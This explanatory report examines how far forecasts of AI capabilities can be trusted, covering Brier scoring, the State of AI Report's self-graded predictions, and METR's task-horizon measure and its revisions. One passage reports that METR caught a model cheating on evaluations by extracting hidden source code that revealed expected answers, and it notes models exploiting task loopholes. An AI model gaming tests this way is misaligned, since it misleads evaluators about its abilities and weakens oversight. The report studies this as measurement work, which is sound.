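# How far forecasts of AI capabilities and effects can be trusted, by lead time and by scale

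## What makes a forecast valid

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, or what effects their use will have, by a given date. Researchers, companies, investors and government agencies make them, for dates from next year to mid-century and on scales from a single test to the whole economy. Other people then plan power stations, budgets and careers around them. A *capability forecast* is about the systems themselves and is usually stated as a test score or a milestone. An *effect forecast* is about the results of their use, such as revenue, adoption, productivity, jobs and electricity demand.

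The *validity* of a forecast is how far the evidence supports relying on it for a given quantity, lead time and scale. A method can therefore be valid for next year's AI test scores but close to worthless for the number of paralegals in one city in 2040. The evidence comes partly from *live forecasts*, recorded before anyone knew the outcome, and partly from *hindcasts*, in which a researcher gives a method only the data available at a past date and compares its output with what followed.

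### The four parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has four parts. The *quantity* is what somebody will later measure or look up. The *lead time* is the time between making the forecast and the date it is about. The *scale* is the size of the unit the forecast covers, which is coarse for the world, a country or an economy, and fine for a region, an occupation or a firm. The *stated uncertainty* is a probability if the forecast is about a yes-or-no event, and a range if it is about a number. The question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, has all four parts. Around the middle of 2026, 820 forecasters put the chance of this happening that year at 21%.

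Many published forecasts leave a part out. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) forecast on 9 October 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard (a public ranking of AI models) within twelve months. The venture investor Nathan Benaich runs this yearly survey of the field with his firm, Air Street Capital. The forecast has a quantity (first place on such a ranking), a lead time (up to a year) and a scale (a country, since any Chinese lab would do), but no probability. It came true in July 2026, according to the scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on a leaderboard for web development.

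The useful evidence depends on the lead time, even when the rest of the question stays the same. For a forecast twelve months ahead, it is the present gap in scores and the pace at which labs release new models. Today's gap is nearly irrelevant to a forecast for 2035, when chip supply, electricity and the training of engineers matter more. No leaderboard of this kind is old enough for anyone to have tested a ten-year forecast on it.

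Changing the other parts of the claim also changes the evidence it needs. If the scale narrows from any Chinese lab to DeepSeek alone, the evidence has to be about that company's chips, staff and release plans, because another lab's success can no longer make up for DeepSeek's bad luck. If the quantity changes from one leaderboard to the overall lead, web development scores no longer settle much; the scorecard describes Kimi K3's win only as a lead on one task. A forecaster who gave the claim a 95% probability would need good reason to think that surprises are rare in cases like this, which takes much more evidence than showing that a Chinese win is more likely than not.

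### Scoring forecasts against a baseline

Meteorologists worked out most of the tools for scoring forecasts, beginning with a mistake described in *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996). In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. Of his 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", 96.6% were correct. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

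Still, Finley had some skill, since tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts but occurred in under 2% of all cases. Percent correct hid this because the easy cases far outnumbered the hard ones. Gilbert proposed crediting a forecaster only for success beyond what would be expected by chance. On his measure, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, Finley scored 0.216.

A *baseline* is a simple rule that a forecast must beat to show that it adds anything, and *skill* is the improvement in accuracy over that baseline. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, lists random chance, no change since the last observation, and the long-run average as the usual baselines. For AI, a fourth baseline, that the recent trend continues, is often harder to beat.

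Forecasts with probabilities need two more ideas. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the probabilities *p* and the outcomes *o*, with *o* equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

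A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If events given probability *p* happen with frequency *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term penalizes bad calibration and is zero when the forecaster states the true frequency. The second term reflects uncertainty that no choice of *p* can remove. Forecasters can therefore expect their lowest score when they state the probability they believe.

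Two invented forecasters, Ann and Ben, forecast five invented events. In earlier years, one in five events of this sort happened, so the baseline for each event is 20%.

| Event, by the end of the year | Happened? | Ann | Ben | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes 90% on a named benchmark | Yes | 95% | 90% | 20% |
| Congress passes an AI licensing law | No | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| A large AI lab buys a chip maker | No | 5% | 10% | 20% |
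| A large AI lab lists its shares | No | 5% | 55% | 20% |
| An open model tops a named leaderboard | No | 95% | 55% | 20% |
| **Hits (right side of 50%)** | | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.1825 | 0.127 | 0.16 |
| **Skill** | | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0 |

Ann's score is the average of four small squared errors (0.05² = 0.0025 each) and one large one (0.95² = 0.9025). Skill is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's, so hers is 1 − 0.1825/0.16, or about −0.14. She was right more often than Ben but still did worse than a rule that ignores the news. Ben made his wrong forecasts with only 55% confidence, which was close to admitting that he didn't know.

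Ann's problem is overconfidence. If she had said 80% and 20% instead of 95% and 5%, her score would have been 0.16, the same as the baseline's. Five events are also far too few to rank forecasters. If the open model had topped that leaderboard, Ann would have scored 0.0025 and Ben 0.107, and she would have looked exceptionally skilled.

### What a single outcome can settle

Suppose a forecaster gives an event 95% and it does not happen. If 95% was the right number, this had one chance in twenty. If the right number was 60%, it had eight chances in twenty. The failure is eight times as probable on the second view, which is strong evidence against the first. (Strictly, one outcome refutes only a forecast of 0% or 100% beyond appeal, but at 95% or 99% it comes close enough for most purposes.)

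A forecaster who said 60% loses much less. The failure had a 40% chance if they were right and a 60% chance if a rival who said 40% was right. Hardly anyone should change their mind over a ratio of 1.5. Similarly, a new American statute or order in 2026 would not prove wrong the 820 Metaculus forecasters who gave it a 21% chance, since such events happen about one time in five.

Testing whether a forecaster's 60% predictions are well calibrated takes many of them. If the forecaster is well calibrated, anywhere from three to nine of ten predicted events could plausibly happen. Out of a hundred, about 60 should happen, give or take 5, so 45 would be good evidence of bad calibration. These ranges assume that the events are independent, but AI events often aren't. One breakthrough or market crash can settle twenty questions at once, so a hundred resolved questions may provide only as much evidence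 as a far smaller number of independent ones.

### Lucky, narrow and useful forecasts

For the same reason, a single correct forecast is weak evidence, and it is weaker still when someone picks it afterwards. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* presents eleven of the survey's best forecasts, including one from 2020 that the neural-network design behind language models would move into computer vision. Benaich's team chose these from 69 graded forecasts. If each of the 69 had only a 20% chance of being right, luck alone would have produced about fourteen correct ones, enough to fill the list.

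Anyone can state a narrow interval. A forecast that a model will score between 81% and 83% on some test next year sounds more expert than one of 60% to 90%, but it takes no more skill to write down. Meteorologists call narrowness "sharpness", and CAWCR points out that it is a property of the forecast alone, so a forecast can be sharp and wrong. Sharpness is useful only when outcomes fall inside the intervals as often as the forecaster said they would.

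A forecast's usefulness is also separate from its validity. The meteorologist Allan Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happened, from its value, which is the benefit to people who use it to make decisions. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes his blunter version: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." CAWCR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. Conversely, a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly but still helps the person who has to issue the public warning. Similarly, a power company might be right to prepare for a surge in data-centre demand that it thinks is only 10% likely, because running short of power would cost so much, but that doesn't make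 the surge any more likely.

### Testing a hit rate: the State of AI Report

Each edition of the State of AI Report ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. Few commentators on AI publish and grade forecasts this way. As of July 2026, the record in State of AI Report (2026) covered 59 forecasts made from 2018 to 2024, of which 31 were hits, 8 were partials and 20 were misses. The hit rate was 53%, or 59% with half credit for partials.

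Whether 53% is good depends on the baseline. Benaich's team rejects a coin flip as the baseline because most of the calls are improbable events, such as a particular deal collapsing, and a forecaster who always said nothing unusual would happen "would score well and say nothing." That objection is fair, but it doesn't supply another baseline. The natural one is the share of comparable events that happen in a given year. The record shows a lot of skill if that share is 20%, but almost none if it is 50%.

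The forecasts also vary widely in difficulty. One from 2019 was that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year; Waymo drove 1.45 million. Two others were that challengers would not dent the market position of the chip maker NVIDIA and that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. Simply predicting "no change" would have been right all three times. In its list of best calls, Benaich's team singles out as difficult the 2024 forecast that an open model would surpass OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, thought the same forecast was easy. Because the team attached no probabilities to its forecasts, this disagreement cannot be settled, and a Brier score cannot be calculated for the whole record.

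A list of forecasts that things *will* happen also omits the events the forecaster missed, so the large events that Benaich's team never mentioned don't lower its score for the year. Finley's table, by contrast, counted tornadoes that struck without a warning.

One batch of forecasts has an outside baseline. When the 2025 edition appeared, Mowshowitz collected odds on its ten forecasts, and OpenAI's model GPT-5-Pro put the expected number of successes at 3.1. The 2026 edition then recorded 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses. The batch fell short of the baseline if only full hits count, but beat it with a score of 4.5 if each partial counts as half. The result therefore depends on the five partials, which the forecasters graded themselves. The comparison is also a little rough, because the wording of one forecast is easier to satisfy in Mowshowitz's post than in the scorecard. This batch brings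 the total to 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 forecasts, and lowers the strict hit rate to 48%.

So how does the team grade itself? Some outsiders say harshly. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) announced a score of 5 out of 10 for the 2024 forecasts, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI policy whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that 7 or 8 would have been defensible. The scorecard has lenient grades too:

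- A 2021 forecast was that small hybrid models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best model had 90.88% accuracy and 2.44 billion parameters. The team counted a hit for a model with 89.53% and 475 million, which missed on accuracy and had about a fifth of the parameters. Under the team's own rule, a threshold approached but not crossed earns a partial.
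- A 2023 forecast was that an AI-generated song would enter the top of the charts. Benaich and Chalmers (2024), in *State of AI Report*, counted a hit partly because, they wrote, it had already happened the year before.
- Another 2023 forecast concerned an AI company acquiring a maker of chips for running models. A note in State of AI Report's scorecard concedes that the 2024 slides broadened this to "acquires or builds", and the grade is a hit.

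The most telling case is a recent forecast, because the State of AI Report team wrote down a standard before grading it. The team predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order against such laws in December 2025. The team then wrote in *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* that if the lawsuits never reached the Court in time, "the miss is ours." The team still graded the forecast as partial on its scorecard, while noting that it had identified no Supreme Court ruling against the order.

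This can happen without bad faith, because the calls are loosely worded and a sympathetic reader, above all the person who wrote them, can usually find something that nearly fits. Benaich also invests in AI companies, and *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition, records that he acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest. As a result, the success rate varies widely with how partials are counted. For the 2025 batch alone, it is 20% if they count for nothing and 70% if they count in full.

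An outside grader with rules fixed in advance would narrow it. Mowshowitz's prediction markets on the ten forecasts lack such a grader, because he chose to settle them by the verdicts of Benaich's team. Their prices therefore partly reflect how traders expect the team to grade itself.

Grading forecasts by degree instead of as hits or misses avoids some disputes over partly correct predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* grades each quantity by whether the world is ahead of or behind the pace in the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. The grades still depend partly on the group's own judgment, though. The group found that the speed-up of AI research from AI tools was behind pace, mainly because it had lowered its own estimate of how large the speed-up had been in early 2025.

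## Whether the score still measures the same thing

Most capability forecasts use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, as a stand-in for something broader, such as the ability to write software. An outside grader with fixed rules can settle whether a model scored 90%, but not whether the score still reflects that broader ability, so a correct forecast of the score can still be wrong about the ability.

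A score can fail to measure what a forecast was about in three ways. It may never have tracked the ability closely, as when a model passes tidy programming tests but fails in a large, badly documented code base. The test may change between the forecast and the outcome, because its makers add tasks, fix errors or run it with different software. Or the test may reach *saturation*, where the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. All three problems have affected the task horizon, a measure that many forecasts of AI progress rely on.

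### How METR builds the task horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the *task horizon* in 2025. A model's task horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) started from 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are short tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the last 7 are eight-hour machine-learning research problems.

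To find out how long the tasks take, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Models fail long tasks more often than short ones, so the researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

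P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the task horizon, the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has an *h* of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1, the curve gives it an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. They also found that, among the best models released since 2019, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months.

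A two-hour horizon means that a model is predicted to pass about half of two-hour tasks. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, or that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

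### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks, unlike most paid work, are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the model is working, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

METR also tested models on real changes to its own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. By that ratio, a "two-hour" task might take someone who knows the project only 7 to 24 minutes.

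A forecast of growth can still be right despite this gap, as long as the gap doesn't widen. If the horizon on real work were always a tenth of the measured one, it would still double every seven months, and each milestone would arrive about 23 months late. Kwa and colleagues found that models had improved at similar rates on the messier and the cleaner tasks, which is some evidence that the gap is constant.

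In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between AI's benchmark results and its performance on real work is widening. In November 2026 he compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance in their own research. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. However, four months is a short period, and staff may give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hold the internal figure down.

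METR has begun to test messier abilities directly, and published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that one task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker where the work requires judgment, but repeated tests are needed to show whether they are catching up.

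### Revisions to the task horizon

METR (2026) replaced version 1.0 of its tasks with version 1.1 in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could exploit a loophole. The total rose to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others.

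| Model | Horizon on version 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon on version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The same models were measured in both versions, but version 1.1 gave the oldest ones lower horizons and the newer ones higher horizons, so the measured doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forecast in the spring of 2025 that GPT-5's horizon would be under three hours would have been right on version 1.0 but wrong on version 1.1.

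Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon. They reasoned that tasks which happen to be easy for their length inflate every model's horizon without changing the trend. This is true only if changing the tasks multiplies every model's horizon by about the same factor, which didn't happen in version 1.1. The growth rate can differ even more between separate tests. When the same researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks.

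METR then found a mistake in its curve fitting, which it corrected on 3 March 2026. The software had penalized steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% success at a longer task length. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained later that month.

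A mistake of 20% is small beside the effect of other choices that a careful analyst could have made. METR worked several of them through for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours:

- Some of the tasks are public, so a model could have met them in training. Without them, the horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR found no sign that the model had memorized the answers and thinks the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.
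- The task lengths are noisy, and the longest ones are probably overestimates. Allowing for this might lower the horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain.
- If the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have been 9 hours.

In the last result, better performance gives a shorter horizon, which looks absurd. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for longer and then drop steeply, which moves the 50% point to shorter tasks.

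Most of these alternatives fall within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. In 2025, the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks were in that range.

### Cheating, harnesses and faulty questions

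Scoring rules can affect a result more than statistical uncertainty does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

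METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is a reasonable way to judge how dangerous a model might be, but the conclusion can't help test a forecast that the trend will continue, because it assumes that the trend has continued.

The software around a model, called a *harness*, can also change the result. It presents the tasks, passes on the model's actions and manages what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026 with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning state between steps. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that its best score was 62.7%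 with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models.

Both figures are valid. A company that wants to use the model would care about its score on the best harness the company can get, while someone comparing models needs to test them all under the same conditions. But a forecast that some model will pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 is true on one harness and, on these scores, not yet true on the other. If the forecaster didn't name the harness, the result can depend on which one the grader chooses.

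Sometimes the questions are wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors that had affected 42% of the problems and replaced the 50 problems in the hardest tier, Tier 4, with 43. A Tier 4 score from 2025 and one from late 2026 are therefore percentages of different sets of problems, though both are called "FrontierMath Tier 4" scores.

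In February 2026, OpenAI stopped supporting SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and familiar problems raise them, so it is hard to say what someone who forecast a score of 95% would have been forecasting. A score may still be available to grade a forecast made for 2027, but it will be a poor measure of coding ability.

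### When a test runs out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 of the task horizon measure as nearly saturated only weeks after its release. By May, METR's tracker carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of the tasks was over 30 hours long, and the best models could do most of them, so there were too few failures to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%.

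METR has since turned to other kinds of evidence. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. The November update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. The longer tasks were necessary, but anyone who made a forecast on version 1.1 now has to translate it to a new scale.

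A saturated test can also make progress appear to stop. ASCII reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected top tier of FrontierMath, which leaves about one of the 43 problems unsolved. Even a far better model could gain at most 2.4 percentage points. The resulting slowdown in scores would come from the test's ceiling, so forecasters could not infer from it that capabilities were slowing.

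New benchmarks can make models look less capable than they are. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test in November that covers fields from chip design to law, and the best model scored 12%. Benchmark makers often keep the problems that current models get wrong, so a low first score partly reflects how they built the test. It is also a poor starting point for a forecast, because while every model scores near zero, large differences in ability barely affect the scores and there is no trend to extrapolate.

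### Joining old scores to new ones

Forecasting far ahead requires a long record of scores, which means joining the scores from one test to those from its successor. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Fabricio Costa, 2026) examines how well this works. It is a single-author preprint based on evidence up to 12 August 2026.

Costa took seven models that METR had measured on both versions of the task horizon and fitted a line relating the logarithms of their version 1.1 scores to those of their version 1.0 scores. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. It would have been 1 if version 1.1 had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. At the fitted slope, if one model's horizon was twice another's on version 1.0, it was about 2.3 times as long on version 1.1. This relation would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, close to the 131 that METR reported.

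Costa calculates that it would take about 31 models, rather than seven, to detect a slope 10% away from 1 with reasonable reliability, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Test makers could reduce this problem by running a planned group of old and new models on both versions of the test before retiring the old version.

Costa assembled 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model) and a METR task horizon. All 35 systems whose developers released the trained model had a compute estimate but no horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. Forecasters who predict horizons from the computing power that companies plan to buy therefore have only seven older systems to calibrate on, and companies didn't choose at random what to disclose.

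METR's version 1.1 programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). A systematic flaw in its tasks would affect all 52 results, so they provide much less confirmation than 52 independent tests would. Costa selected the systems for a particular analysis and doesn't claim that they represent the whole field, and a different selection would give a different percentage. Selection is less likely to explain the lack of compute figures for recent closed models, which reflects what companies publish.

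### How Epoch puts benchmarks on one scale

Epoch tries to get around saturation by combining many benchmarks, so that new ones can take over as old ones run out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and relates them to the scores with the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses:

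score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

As an invented example, suppose every slope is 1 and an old test has difficulty 0. Model A scores 50% on the old test, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on it, which on this curve means a capability 2 units above the test's difficulty, so B's capability is 2. B also scores 50% on a new test, so that test's difficulty is 2. Model C takes only the new test and scores 88%, so its capability is 4. A and C are on the same scale, although they never took the same test, because B took both.

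The real calculation chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since such models do little to connect the tests. They set the zero and the unit by convention, using an old language test called WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The public index uses the same approach but rescales the numbers.

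The method assumes that a single number can capture a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Still, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average.

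### Whether the steps are equal

An arbitrary zero is harmless if people remember that it rules out ratios. The year 2000 was not twice as late as the year 1000, for example, but ten years are the same length anywhere in the calendar. The more serious objection to AI scales is that their steps aren't known to be equal. No one knows whether a gain from 1.6 to 2.1 on Epoch's scale is the same amount of improvement as a gain from 2.1 to 2.6.

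The objection is clearest when the index is compared with the task horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's horizon rises roughly linearly with its capability score, so an increase of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that multiplies by about 7.6 each year. The same progress looks linear when plotted as a score and exponential when plotted as a horizon, and the data do not show which scale is right.

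Hours are a doubtful unit of capability. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. (The first figure predates the March correction, which lowered recent horizons, so the real gap may be larger.) If every minute counted equally, this one upgrade would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids that absurd result, but people take them because the answer looks more sensible, not because anyone has measured capability and found it to be logarithmic.

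Epoch's index has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. When the curve has a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. They are equal because the researchers chose a logistic curve and applied its shape to every benchmark. Other S-shaped curves can fit similar data but put different distances between the models.

Costa's audit compares six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with their scores on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope is 0.976 on the logistic scale, which suggests that the new test only shifts the scores, but 1.312 on raw percentages, which suggests that it stretches them.

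Test makers design new benchmarks to separate the current best models. If the newer tests pick up finer differences than the older ones, the same real progress could produce larger gains in score. The slope *α* is meant to correct for this, but it does so reliably only if the assumed shape of the curve is right.

METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own benchmark index. Changing the index's zero or unit would not alter that ratio, but stretching or compressing the top of the scale would, and the interval doesn't account for this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

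An index can still be useful for forecasting. Stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the models. A forecaster can also convert a predicted capability back into a score on a particular benchmark, which other people can check. And lags between developers don't depend on the size of the steps. If one lab reaches in June the level that another reached in January, it is five months behind on any version of the scale. So a forecast that progress will double in speed needs a scale with equal steps, but a forecast that open models will match today's best closed model within a year doesn't need one.

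## Testing a forecasting method on the past

Once forecasters have a consistent series of scores, they can test a method on it with a hindcast, without waiting years for new outcomes. A proper hindcast has six steps:

1. Write down the whole method, including how it selects data and sets its parameters.
2. Choose the past dates to forecast from, by a rule that ignores how the forecasts will turn out.
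3. For each date, collect only the data that people had at the time.
4. Run the method and record the forecast, with its stated uncertainty.
5. Compare its error with the error of a baseline, such as "no change".
6. Repeat for the other dates and report every result.

A curve fitted to all the data is chosen to pass close to those points, so its good fit is little evidence of where the next point will be, though people often present it as a test. With enough adjustable parameters, a curve can pass through every past point exactly and still forecast terribly. A hindcast takes more work, but it checks the curve against outcomes that were not used to fit it.

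Live forecasts are a stricter test than hindcasts, because a hindcast depends on the researcher keeping the outcome out of the forecast. A live record also tests the forecaster's judgment about which method to use and when to override it. But testing ten starting dates a year apart, each with a two-year lead time, takes eleven years with live forecasts, whereas the hindcasts might take an afternoon if the data already exist.

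### A worked example

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a task horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months. What would that rate have predicted for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025? The two releases were 986 days apart. Counting seven months as 212 days, that is 4.65 doublings:

3.5 × 2^4.65 ≈ 88 minutes

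METR's figure for Opus 4.5 in January 2026 was 320 minutes, or 3.6 times the forecast. The trend line would need another 1.9 doublings, or about 13 months, to reach that figure, so the forecast was roughly a year behind.

A "no change" forecast would have been 3.5 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings too low. The trend's error is 71% smaller than this baseline's when measured in doublings, but only 27% smaller when measured in minutes (232 minutes against about 317). Doublings are the more natural unit for something that grows by multiplication, but whoever runs the test should choose the unit before seeing which one makes the method look better.

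This test also has leakage. The seven-month rate comes from models released between 2019 and early 2025, so nobody could have known it in March 2023. The starting figure comes from version 1.1 of METR's tasks, which dates from January 2026. With the version 1.0 figures (5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5), the same calculation gives a forecast of 136 minutes, and the outcome is 2.1 times the forecast instead of 3.6 times.

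The choice of which quantity to forecast also leaks later information into the test. METR introduced the task horizon in 2025, and it attracted attention partly because the results formed such a neat line. A forecaster in 2023 would have had to pick it from many possible measures without knowing how neat the results would be.

A clean test from March 2023 would need a set of tasks that already existed then. The forecaster would measure only the models already released, estimate a growth rate from those few scores, and record a forecast with a range. The tasks and scoring would then have to stay fixed until Opus 4.5 was tested on the same tasks. No such record exists, so the hindcast can only be approximate.

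Repeating the test from other starting points still helps. The table shows forecasts of Opus 4.5's horizon made by applying the seven-month rate to each of five models, using the January 2026 figures.

| Starting model | Horizon at start (minutes) | Lead time (months) | Forecast (minutes) | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 32 | 88 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.6 | 25 | 42 | 7.7 |
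| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 | 9 | 146 | 2.2 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 | 7 | 250 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 | 4 | 306 | 1.05 |

All five forecasts are too low, which suggests that seven months was too slow a rate for this period. The forecast from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is the worst, even though its lead time is shorter than that of the forecast above it. OpenAI's update had barely changed the horizon from eight months earlier, so the line started from an unusually low point. A better method would start from a line through several recent models, so that one weak or strong release matters less.

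The last three rows avoid the worst leak, because Kwa and colleagues' data ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the five rows are not independent tests, because they all compare a forecast with the same measurement of Opus 4.5. An error in that measurement would affect every row. If the model's true horizon were 20% lower than measured, for example, the forecast from GPT-5 would be too high.

### Hindcasts of benchmark scores

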